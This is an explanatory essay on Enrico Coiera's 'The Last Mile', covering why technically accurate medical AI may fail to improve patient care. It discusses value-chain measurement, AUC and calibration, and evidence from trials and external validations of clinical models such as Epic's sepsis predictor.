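# Enrico Coiera's "The Last Mile": why accurate medical AI may not improve care

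## What the essay says

Since about 1970, researchers have worked on artificial intelligence programs that help with clinical tasks such as reading scans, diagnosing disease and choosing treatments. By 2019, several groups had built programs that did roughly as well as specialists on stored patient data. In *The Last Mile*, Coiera (2019) argued that a program with excellent technical scores may still do little to improve patients' care, and that researchers should spend more of their effort on the stage when a program enters a working hospital or clinic.

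Enrico Coiera earned a medical degree in Sydney and a PhD in computer science, then spent most of the 1990s at Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Bristol, according to his American Medical Informatics Association biography. He now directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University in Sydney and in 2025 became the first non-American named a Distinguished Fellow by the American College of Medical Informatics, according to Macquarie University's *Macquarie healthcare pioneer honoured for international leadership in AI and health informatics* (2025).

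Coiera's essay is a "viewpoint", an opinion piece of about three pages in the Journal of Medical Internet Research. It has no new data and 14 references, six of them to work that Coiera wrote or co-wrote. The journal invited him to write for its 20th anniversary issue, and the call for papers, JMIR Publications' *Happy Birthday JMIR*, lists his piece under a working title about "bringing digital health into real-world settings" that doesn't mention AI. The working title fits the essay, because Coiera writes that his point about local conditions holds for digital health in general and for any new process or technology. Much of the argument would still hold if "electronic records" replaced "AI".

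The journal also marks the essay as a comment on its article e16194, probably through a clerical error. That article is Musk (2019), *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels*, a white paper from the company Neuralink about electrodes that a robot threads into the brain. Coiera never mentions brain implants. The white paper links to four comments, none of them his. The journal's editor, Eysenbach (2019), also counts four commentaries on it in *Celebrating 20 Years of Open Access and Innovation at JMIR Publications*, and groups Coiera's essay with the papers on AI in medicine instead.

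The argument uses a handful of technical terms:

- A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from examples, where older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand.
- Training data are the examples from which the model derives its rules. Test data are further examples that the developers hold back and use afterwards to score it.
- Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test correctly flags.
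- Specificity is the share of well people it correctly clears.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one number for how well a model ranks ill above well patients across all possible alarm thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen well one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- A sociotechnical system is people, their work and their technology seen as one system whose parts shape each other.
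- Implementation science is the study of how new practices and tools are taken up, adapted and kept in use in real organisations.

### The argument in order

Coiera begins from the sociotechnical view, taken from earlier writers on hospital computing, that nobody can usefully separate information technology from the way people use it. He concludes that the choice of technology should depend on the problem. A new technique makes new kinds of solution possible, but we can learn only from the real world which problems most deserve solving and which kind of solution suits them. So even when a demonstration succeeds, another solution might have been better, or the problem might not have mattered much.

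Coiera then divides AI research into two agendas. The technical agenda seeks new methods and architectures that extend what machines can do, while the applied agenda studies how to use them well in the sociotechnical world. Coiera thinks the field leans too far towards the technical agenda because of what he calls "technology neophilia", a love of the new. One of his reasons for turning to real-world applications is that hard practical problems still need major technical advances.

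Coiera had published both ideas before this 2019 essay. He cites his 1995 BMJ article *Medical Informatics* for the maxim that the problem should shape the technology, and his *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (1996) for the two agendas. In the 1996 paper, he looked back on 25 years of the field and judged it unsuccessful, "if success is judged as making an impact on the practice of medicine". He wrote that researchers had turned inward, to problems at the crossroads of medicine and computer science, and should now look for solutions to problems at the heart of medical practice. He expected the growing emphasis on evidence-based practice to help.

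Between 1996 and 2019, the dominant techniques changed almost completely, from programs built largely on hand-written medical knowledge to models trained on large datasets. Coiera thought the same complaint applied in both periods, which is some evidence that the problem does not come from any one technique. But an author with a settled view would also be expected to repeat the complaint, and the essay has no data to separate the two explanations.

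The division into miles is the main addition of 2019. The phrase "last mile" comes from telecommunications and delivery, where the final stretch to each customer's door is often the most expensive. Coiera applies it to data-driven technologies such as machine learning and sets out three stages:

- In the first mile, developers gather data, label them if necessary and clean them. Models often need large amounts of good data, so a bottleneck here holds up everything after it.
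- In the middle mile, they build algorithms from the data and test their technical performance. Among the difficulties are bias, results that other groups cannot reproduce, the confusion of correlation with cause, and overfitting, in which a model matches quirks of its training data that do not recur elsewhere.
- In the last mile, they embed the algorithm in real processes and test whether real outcomes change.

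The three-mile scheme is less precise than it looks. Coiera lists "generalizability", meaning how well a model performs on patients unlike those it was trained on, as a middle-mile challenge, and then lists generalisation again among the problems of the last mile. More awkwardly, the first mile starts only after someone has chosen the task, so the decision Coiera cares about most, which problem to work on, falls outside all three.

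In Coiera's account, the last mile is different because AI "does not do anything on its own". A model that reads a scan produces a label or a number. The patient benefits only if a clinician sees that output and acts differently because of it, and if the different action matters to the patient's health. Coiera had made a similar point earlier in the year in a comment in *The Lancet Oncology*, writing that health systems, not algorithms, treat patients, at least for now.

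### The thyroid example

That comment accompanied a study that became the essay's only worked example. In *Diagnosis of thyroid cancer using deep convolutional neural network models*, Li and colleagues (2019) used ultrasound scans of the thyroid, a gland in the neck, to train models of a type suited to images. They then compared the result with six radiologists on new scans. In one of these comparisons, the model was slightly less sensitive than the radiologists, detecting 93.4% of the cancers while they detected 96.9%. It was also far more specific, correctly clearing 86.1% of the scans without cancer, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists.

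Coiera grants that this is "a technical feat" but doubts that it is a meaningful one, because of overdiagnosis, the detection of real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Some thyroid cancers grow so slowly that a person can live out a normal life without knowing about them. Li and colleagues open their own paper with this problem, attributing the steady rise in thyroid cancer to overdiagnosis and overtreatment caused by the wide use of sensitive imaging for screening. They report that most of the growth is in slow-growing and early-stage tumours, while advanced cancer has increased only marginally. Advanced cases should have fallen if doctors were mainly catching dangerous tumours sooner, or climbed along with the early ones if many more people were truly falling ill. Neither has happened, which suggests that many of the additional patients have tumours that would have stayed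 harmless.

Coiera argues that such patients need "more nuanced and less aggressive approaches to management", not necessarily better diagnosis. Doctors might, for example, watch a small tumour for years before deciding whether to operate.

This complaint would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 scans show cancer, and that half of those cancers would never cause symptoms. (Both figures are invented.) At the rates in Li and colleagues' comparison, the radiologists would flag 194 of the cancers and raise 325 false alarms, and the model would flag 187 and raise 111. A model with 100% sensitivity and specificity would flag all 200 and raise no false alarms, but 100 people would then be candidates for treatment that cannot do them any good. Greater accuracy could not help them, because the model is already right that they have cancer, and the problem is the task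 its developers chose for it.

Two American physicians, Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch, developed the same thought soon afterwards in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Riboldi's (2020) summary of their article, *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis*, developers train these models on images that pathologists have sorted into "cancer" and "not cancer", which could make diagnosis faster and more consistent but also increase overdiagnosis. Healthcare IT News quotes them as saying there is "no single right answer" to what constitutes cancer. The patient cares whether a tumour will go on to cause symptoms, which a label fixed on a single day does not record. Adamson and Welch suggest giving up the two-way sorting, which would mean changing the labels, a first-mile task. A failure that becomes visible only in the clinic can therefore start in the data, which gives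 Coiera a good reason to object, later in the essay, to developers who finish one mile before they think about the next.

The example supports Coiera's argument less neatly than he suggests, though, because false alarms and overdiagnosis are different harms, and the model did well on false alarms. In the invented clinic above, 214 people with harmless lumps would avoid a wrong suspicion of cancer, and some would also avoid a needle biopsy. Coiera does not mention this benefit. The model also would not have added to overdiagnosis on the same scans, since it flagged slightly fewer cancers than the radiologists did. It could add to overdiagnosis if quick, cheap reading led clinics to scan many more people. The case supports Coiera's point that a better detector can leave the main harm untouched, but it does not establish that this detector would be useless.

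### How strong the claim is

Coiera sorts the difficulties of the last mile under three headings.

- Measurement: sensitivity, specificity and AUC describe how well a model does its assigned task, while benefit to patients depends on a long run of later events that he calls the information value chain.
- Generalisation and calibration: a model trained on past data from one population may do worse on another population, or on the same one after it has changed, so its users may have to adjust it and keep watching it.
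- Local context: no two organisations have the same network of people, processes and technologies, so the same tool will fit one better than another.

He proposes developing AI in short, repeated cycles close to the people who will use it, gathering data, building algorithms and shaping the surrounding work together. The three miles describe a habit he wants the field to drop, which is easy to miss because they are the most memorable part of the essay. PCHSS, a research partnership in which Coiera is an investigator, correctly reports that he advocates moving away from the linear three-mile framework in its summary, *Greater Consideration of Real-World Application in Development of AI Technologies for Health*.

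The central claim is modest. According to the abstract, the challenges of the last mile "may make technically high-performing systems perform poorly", and the abstract that Coiera submitted in September 2019 already had the same "may", so the caution was his from the start and not something a reviewer extracted. In the body of the essay he calls success at an early stage of the chain "necessary, but not sufficient" for impact in the real world. He does not say that accurate systems usually fail, and he gives no estimate of how often they do. Nor is he an opponent of medical AI. Macquarie University lists him as first author of a national policy roadmap on AI in healthcare, published in July 2026 under the title *Don't Walk. Run.*

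Coiera also makes two stronger claims without citing a source for either. He writes that technology developed for its own sake "quickly comes to grief" in the last mile, and that it is a "common" experience to see a high-performing algorithm deteriorate on a new population.

Coiera needs these stronger statements because the modest claim alone does not support his recommendation. A single accurate system that failed to help patients would prove that technical success is not sufficient, and few people would dispute that. But Coiera wants researchers to shift effort from technical demonstrations to implementation. Whether they should depends on how often good models fail in use, how much harm those failures do, and whether work on implementation would prevent them with fewer resources than better models would. If nine in ten accurate systems improved care as soon as a hospital switched them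 on, the essay's central claim would still be true, but its advice would be poor.

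## Measuring accuracy and measuring benefit

To find out how often accurate systems fail to help patients, researchers have to measure what happens after a system gives its answer. Coiera's method for this is the information value chain, which the essay mentions only briefly. He explains it in a textbook chapter from the same year. There, Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, divides the path from a computer to a patient's health into five steps:

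1. Interaction: someone uses the system.
2. Information received: the user learns something from it.
3. Decision changed: the user decides differently as a result.
4. Care process altered: the patient gets different care.
5. Outcome changed: the patient's health turns out differently.

In Coiera's example, a clinician opens a patient's electronic record and reads the laboratory results. Most add nothing new, but one leads the clinician to stop one drug and prescribe another. The patient may then do better, do worse or stay the same.

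Events usually become rarer and more valuable along the chain. Clinicians open records far more often than a record changes their minds, but preventing one harmful prescription matters more than saving a few clicks. Coiera combines the two with a formula from decision theory:

expected utility = probability × utility

Utility here is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone prefers an outcome. Coiera applies the formula to a genetic test that shows which of two drugs will suit a patient. The clinician has a 0.4 chance of finding the result in the record, and finding it has a utility of 0.9, so its expected utility is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance of missing it is 0.6, and treating without it has a utility of only 0.1, which gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Coiera subtracts the second figure from the first and values the information at 0.30. (The chapter misprints the last line as 0.36 – 0.6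 = 0.3.)

A bigger problem than the misprint is that the method subtracts the value of missing the result from the value of finding it, although both are possible consequences of one choice, to look in the record. Coiera himself defines the value of information by comparing carrying on as before with being able to make a new decision. By that definition, looking is worth 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42, carrying on without looking is worth 0.1, and the information is worth the difference, 0.32. The gap between the two methods is small here, but if the chance of finding the result were 5%, Coiera's subtraction would give –0.05, as if a free look at the record did harm. The corrected version gives 0.04. It also fits his rule that information has no value when it changes no decision or outcome, since the two utilities would then be equal.

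Coiera doesn't expect every tool to reach the fifth step. A video consultation, for example, succeeds if it saves a trip to the doctor at a reasonable cost and patients do no worse.

### Finding the weak step

Coiera's longer example is audit and feedback, in which clinical teams receive regular reports on the quality of their work. He adapts the counts from a 2016 study of heart rehabilitation that he wrote with Gude and Peek. Each report covered 18 quality indicators. In the last column below, Coiera multiplies a step's utility by the probabilities of all the steps up to that point.

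| Step | Events | Share of previous step | Utility | Expected utility along the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Information received | 614 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Decision changed | 379 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Care process altered | 31 | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.028 |
| Outcome changed | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |

The first drop, from 1,000 indicators to the 614 that showed a problem, is mostly harmless because the others needed no action. The serious loss comes at the fourth step, where teams carried out changes for 31 of the 379 problems they had decided to act on. Coiera concludes that a better tool would not have changed the outcome, and that the teams may have needed more resources and leadership.

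Some arithmetic supports Coiera on where to intervene. If a more persuasive report had led the teams to take on all 614 problems, and they had still completed 8%, they would have made about 50 changes. Completing half of the original 379 would have produced about 190. The zero in the last row is weaker evidence that the changes didn't help patients, because if one change in 20 truly improved a patient's outcome, 31 changes would still produce no improvements about a fifth of the time. The teams carried out too few of their plans for the table to show that the plans were useless, and Coiera would need many more completed changes to find out.

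### Why AUC can mislead

Coiera also criticizes AUC as a measure because it covers every alarm threshold, while a hospital may do best to stay within one part of that range.

Suppose 200 of a hospital's 10,000 patients have a dangerous infection, and two models can raise an alarm about it. (All the figures here are invented.) Staff can tolerate false alarms for 5% of the 9,800 patients without the infection, or 490 false alarms, which is a specificity of 95%. At that setting, the first model detects 120 of the infected patients and the second detects 80. About one in five of the first model's alarms is real, compared with about one in seven of the second's.

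The two models can still have the same AUC, because the second may do better at settings that the hospital would never use. If staff could tolerate 2,940 false alarms (a specificity of 70%), the second model might find 154 ill patients and the first 142. Joining these points with straight lines gives each model an AUC of about 0.78. A buyer who compared only the AUCs would miss that the first model finds 40 more ill patients at the only setting the ward could use.

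*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study of mammograms (breast X-rays), reported an AUC of 0.928 for a commercial model. Two other commercial models had scored 0.928 and 0.921 on Norwegian data, so AUC gives a buyer little reason to prefer any of them. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the model placed 93.5% in the highest of ten risk categories, while its older version placed 87.1% there. That share matters more than the AUC to a clinic that sends only the highest category to a second radiologist.

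AUC is still useful early in development, for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. Reporting sensitivity at a tolerable specificity would fix most of the problem described here, though sensitivity is still a measure of accuracy.

### How often researchers have measured outcomes

Early studies seldom followed a system beyond its accuracy. Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of machine learning-based clinical decision support systems*, searched for work published between January 2016 and April 2021. Among 1,255 results, they found 32 studies that evaluated a machine learning tool used by health professionals. They worked at Coiera's research centre and used his value chain to sort the effects, which were mixed. In two studies of sepsis alarms, most clinicians did not change their view of the patient's risk. In two others, one of them a randomised trial, patients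 had shorter hospital stays and fewer died, so some early systems did reach the fifth step of the chain.

More recent evidence from primary care is still limited. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, looked for studies published from 2011 to 2025 and found ten that evaluated AI tools in routine use. Only two trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as symptoms or the ability to function, and neither showed a benefit. Some tools did help at earlier steps, such as diagnosis. AI reading of heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%.

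One of the ten shows that a system can miss patients because it cannot assess them. A glaucoma model used in two Australian general practices had a sensitivity of 65%, but only 277 of the 414 people recruited had eye photographs that could be analysed. If people with glaucoma were as likely as everyone else to have a usable photograph, the system would have flagged about 44% of those who had the disease.

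### From information to decisions

The early steps of the chain are most likely to fail when the public uses chatbots, because the user has no medical training. In an Oxford randomised study, about 1,300 people in the UK read descriptions of medical situations, tried to name the condition and chose what to do, such as calling their GP. Some used one of three AI chatbots, and a control group used any other resource they liked, such as an internet search. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the chatbot users identified relevant conditions in roughly a third of cases and chose the right action in less than 44%, which was no better than the control group.

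The benefit was therefore lost at or before the third step, the decision, but these totals do not show exactly where. Users may have left out a symptom, the chatbot may have answered badly, or users may have ignored a good answer, and each failure needs a different fix. The people in the study were also not ill themselves, and someone in real pain might describe symptoms more fully or take advice more seriously.

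Companies have since replaced their chatbots, but one of the researchers writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Tests of newer models only partly support this. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes one that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, both from 2025. Only a few of the models ever recommended self-treatment, and there was no case suited to self-treatment that all the models got right every time. This is a real fault because needless visits waste patients' and clinics' time. But the test had no human users, so it provides little evidence about whether people now benefit more from talking to a chatbot. Finding out would take a new randomised study with human users.

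### From decisions to outcomes

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested one AI assistant in two large studies. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete an internship. The assistant, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it detects no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern and a red warning for a serious one. The clinical officer has to acknowledge a red warning but can overrule it.

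The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half the clinical officers in each clinic access to the assistant. Independent doctors who did not know which group a visit came from rated the notes from 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits.

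Penda did much more than give clinicians a capable model. An earlier version of the assistant waited for clinicians to click a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda made the new version run automatically, but in the first month clinicians with the assistant left almost as many serious (red) warnings unresolved as the comparison group, whose warnings were hidden from them. The staff then sped up the software, coached individual clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% with the assistant and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the assistant in the first month, too small a difference to distinguish from chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the active rollout. That is plausible, but clinicians were also gaining experience,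 the software was improving, and nobody randomised the coaching.

Another weakness is that the doctors rated written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could improve the ratings more than it improves care. History-taking errors fell the most, by 32%, and better notes would affect that category most. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Even with complete data, there was little room for improvement, because about 96% of patients recovered at least somewhat with or without the AI.

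A randomised trial designed to measure outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), followed within days. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 patients. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency care or a missed diagnosis. The AI group had 102 failures among 4,693 patients (2.2%), and the control group had 94 among 4,654 (2.0%).

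These raw figures slightly favour the control group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Adjusting was reasonable because the mix of clinics differed greatly between the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. The adjusted result is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower odds to 8% higher.

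The assistant did improve the earlier steps. In a review of 2,000 visits, expert doctors were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan in the AI group; the odds were about 1.7 times as high for each. The experts also examined 1,000 red warnings and judged about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in another 57.3%. Much as in Coiera's audit example, the losses came after clinicians had received good information.

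The fourth step is harder to judge. The better treatment plans suggest that care changed, but Agweyu and colleagues found no clear difference in correct antibiotic use, treatment for high blood pressure or referrals for malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

The trial does not rule out that the assistant helps patients. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failure, which is a large effect to expect from software that comments on notes. Their estimate allows for anything from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network, so some clinicians in the control group may already have learned from the assistant. Some benefits would also hardly show up within 14 days. WNYC's *This AI tool promises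 a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. One such case cannot establish how often this happens, but a few among 10,000 visits could matter a great deal to the families while barely changing the average.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The most favourable of these results comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a model scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

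This arrangement cut the reading workload by 44% and raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women, according to the expert panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. But finding more cancers does not necessarily benefit patients, as the thyroid example showed. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found between rounds or within two years of a woman's last round.

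In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, in a trial of about 106,000 women. The trial was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, meaning that it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers, and it succeeded. It did not show that AI was better, because the confidence interval for the 12% lower rate runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction.

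Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The rise in sensitivity is limited evidence of benefit because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so it goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have caused harm. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 may include dangerous tumours that would have surfaced later, and finding those early could save lives, but some may be overdiagnosed. The expert panel leans towards real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can be overdiagnosed too. Comparing how many cancers appear in each group at later screening rounds would help to distinguish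 early detection from overdiagnosis, since early detection should leave fewer cancers to find in the AI group.

The saving in radiologists' time doesn't depend on the answer. By the standard Coiera applied to video consultations, a tool that removes 44% of the reading work without a meaningful rise in missed cancers has already succeeded, and he allows that early steps can provide most of the value where skilled staff are scarce. The model in MASAI could also affect patients' care more easily than the Penda assistant could, because its score determined how many radiologists read each image and the screening programme already had procedures for recalling and treating women.

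## Why a model can work in one hospital and fail in another

The MASAI trial took place in one country's screening programme, and both Penda studies in one network of clinics, so a hospital elsewhere cannot count on the same results from the same tool. Coiera argues that results may differ because the new patients are unlike those in the training data, which he discusses under generalisation and calibration, or because the new organisation is unlike the old one, which he calls local context.

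### The same model with different patients

Suppose a model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A city hospital runs it on 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. The model flags 80 of the ill patients and 90 of the 900 well ones, so about 47% of its alarms are true. Now suppose a rural hospital runs the same model on 1,000 patients, of whom only 50 are ill. There the model flags 40 ill patients and 95 well ones, so about 30% of its alarms are true.

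The model makes mistakes at the same rate in both places, but the rural staff have to check more than two false alarms for every true one, and they may start to ignore the model. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are true. A hospital that knows how common the illness is among its own patients can calculate this value before buying the model, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

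Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, may look different in a patient who arrives at the hospital with it than in one who develops it weeks after a transplant. A model trained on the first kind of patient may miss more cases in the second, and lowering the alarm threshold would reduce missed cases only by adding false alarms.

Poor calibration is a separate fault. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the event. A model that predicts double each patient's true risk still ranks patients in the right order, so its AUC is unaffected. But a hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 20% will treat people whose true risk is just over 10%.

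Poor calibration is also the easiest fault to repair. Analysts compare the model's predictions with what happened to local patients and rescale the predictions, which doesn't change how the model ranks patients. If the ranking is poor, they have to refit the model by using local data to re-estimate how much each symptom or test result should count.

### Epic's models outside the company's own tests

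Coiera gave no source for his remark that good algorithms often perform worse on new populations, but there is now evidence for it. That evidence exists largely because one company, Epic Systems, supplies electronic records to a large share of American hospitals and offers them all the same predictive models.

Epic released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 admissions and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model*, 2021). At the threshold they examined, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct.

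These figures appear in a review by Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, which combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models. Five models had enough studies to pool:

| What the model predicts | Epic's own AUC | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
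| Sepsis (version 1) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five did worse on average than Epic had reported, which supports Coiera's remark, but the drops ranged from trivial to severe. The choice of patients may also explain part of the drop. Two of the three end-of-life studies covered only people with cancer, who are more alike than the general public and therefore harder to rank by risk. The third study, of older adults in general, found an AUC of 0.82.

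The best counterexample is the deterioration index, which Cummings and colleagues tested in 2023 at the University of Michigan and Hurley Medical Center, two very different health systems. Its AUC was 0.83 at both. But 4.5% of patients deteriorated at Michigan and 2.5% at Hurley, and that difference affects the share of alarms that are true. Assuming a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 91% at both, about 21% of alarms would be true at Michigan and 12% at Hurley. In a later study of seven hospitals, however, the index's AUC varied from 0.72 to 0.85.

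The sepsis model's performance varied more. Lyons and colleagues tested it in 2023 at nine hospitals in one network and found AUCs from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. It did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common. A simple calculation like the one for the city and rural hospitals would not predict this, because it assumes that only the number of ill patients changes.

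The model probably had another problem besides the move to new hospitals. It used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could be counted as "predicting" sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. A model with that flaw would perform worse than expected even in the hospital where its developers built it. But the flaw does not easily explain why the results differed so much among nine hospitals in the same network.

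### Where the sepsis model stands now

In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can train further on its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, which covered 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems that had all trained the model locally. To compare the four fairly, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

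| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold needed (0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Alarms that were true | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the model outperformed the old one at all four hospitals, where the old version's AUC had ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital still could not use another's settings. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory.

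MetroHealth's model was more accurate than Oregon's by both AUC and specificity, but a smaller share of its alarms were true because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as at Oregon, about half of MetroHealth's alarms would have been true.

The table also leaves out some patients. In the first hour of a visit, the model gives no reliable score until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues excluded people who already had sepsis by then and had no result. That removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan. If they are included, the model caught about 54% of all cases at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of these patients without the model, since they were already ill on arrival. Still, some of the difference between the two sites depends on how fast a hospital draws and tests blood rather than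 on the algorithm.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from local training, because all four systems trained the model locally and Epic had also changed the type of model and its predictors. The alarms also remain a burden, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 of them for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Wong and colleagues did not study whether patients did better.

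### When the patients or the measurements change

A model can also lose accuracy within the same hospital as patients, practice or data change over time. This change in performance is called drift. Coiera mentions seasonal illness and disease outbreaks as causes. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) add ageing populations, new treatments and new ways of recording data, and conclude that every model has an expiry date, usually unstated.

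Some causes are ordinary, such as a change of laboratory test. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a hospital that changed its test for troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, while it was introducing a model to warn of deterioration. The new test had a different sensitivity, so its results no longer matched the scale the model was built to use. A laboratory could make such a change for good reasons without knowing that any software depended on the old test.

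Hospitals can recalibrate a model on a fixed schedule, but some updates will be unnecessary and others will come too late. Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues built a system that instead compares predictions with outcomes as the outcomes arrive (Vanderbilt University Medical Center, 2020). It warns the hospital's IT team when the two diverge and selects the data that the team should use to update the model.

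This works best when the outcome soon appears in the record, as a death in hospital does. For a model that reads scans, someone usually has to check the images again. A clinician interviewed for *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) said that hospitals should keep auditing 10% of them. If a clinic takes 1,000 images a month, 50 of them from ill patients, and the model's sensitivity is 80%, the model misses ten ill patients a month and the audit finds one of them on average. If sensitivity fell to 60%, the audit would find two on average. But even at 80%, it would find two or more in about a quarter of months by chance, so the clinic could need many months to notice that its model was missing twice as many patients.

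### A model that seems to fail because it works

Coiera ends his discussion of calibration with a problem from Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*. The more a model and the care it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of death, and the hospital alerts staff to anyone above 20%. The staff watch these patients closely and treat them early, and 15 die instead of 30. An analyst then finds that the model predicted twice as many deaths as occurred, and recalibrates it to estimate a 15% risk for similar patients. Those patients no longer trigger an alert, so they lose the extra care, and deaths go back up to 30 in every 100. At the next review, the analyst will find that the model underestimates the risk and will raise its estimates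 again.

Other measures mislead in the same way. Suppose the hospital has another 900 patients below the threshold, and 45 of them die. Without the alerts, there would have been 75 deaths, 30 of them among the patients the model had ranked as high risk, so its sensitivity would have been 40%. With the alerts, 15 of those 30 patients survive. The high-risk group then accounts for only 15 of 60 deaths, and the model's sensitivity appears to drop to 25%.

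A model that overestimated the risk would also produce a record of 30 predicted deaths and 15 actual ones. An analyst would need to recalibrate that model but leave the successful one unchanged, and cannot tell from the predictions and deaths alone which one the hospital has.

Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that refitting a model may not always be the best response. They propose that developers build the treatments into the model along with the outcome, and that hospitals monitor models closely once they are in use. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims*, agree about the problem but think that building in treatments is not enough, because a model can include a treatment and still get its effect wrong.

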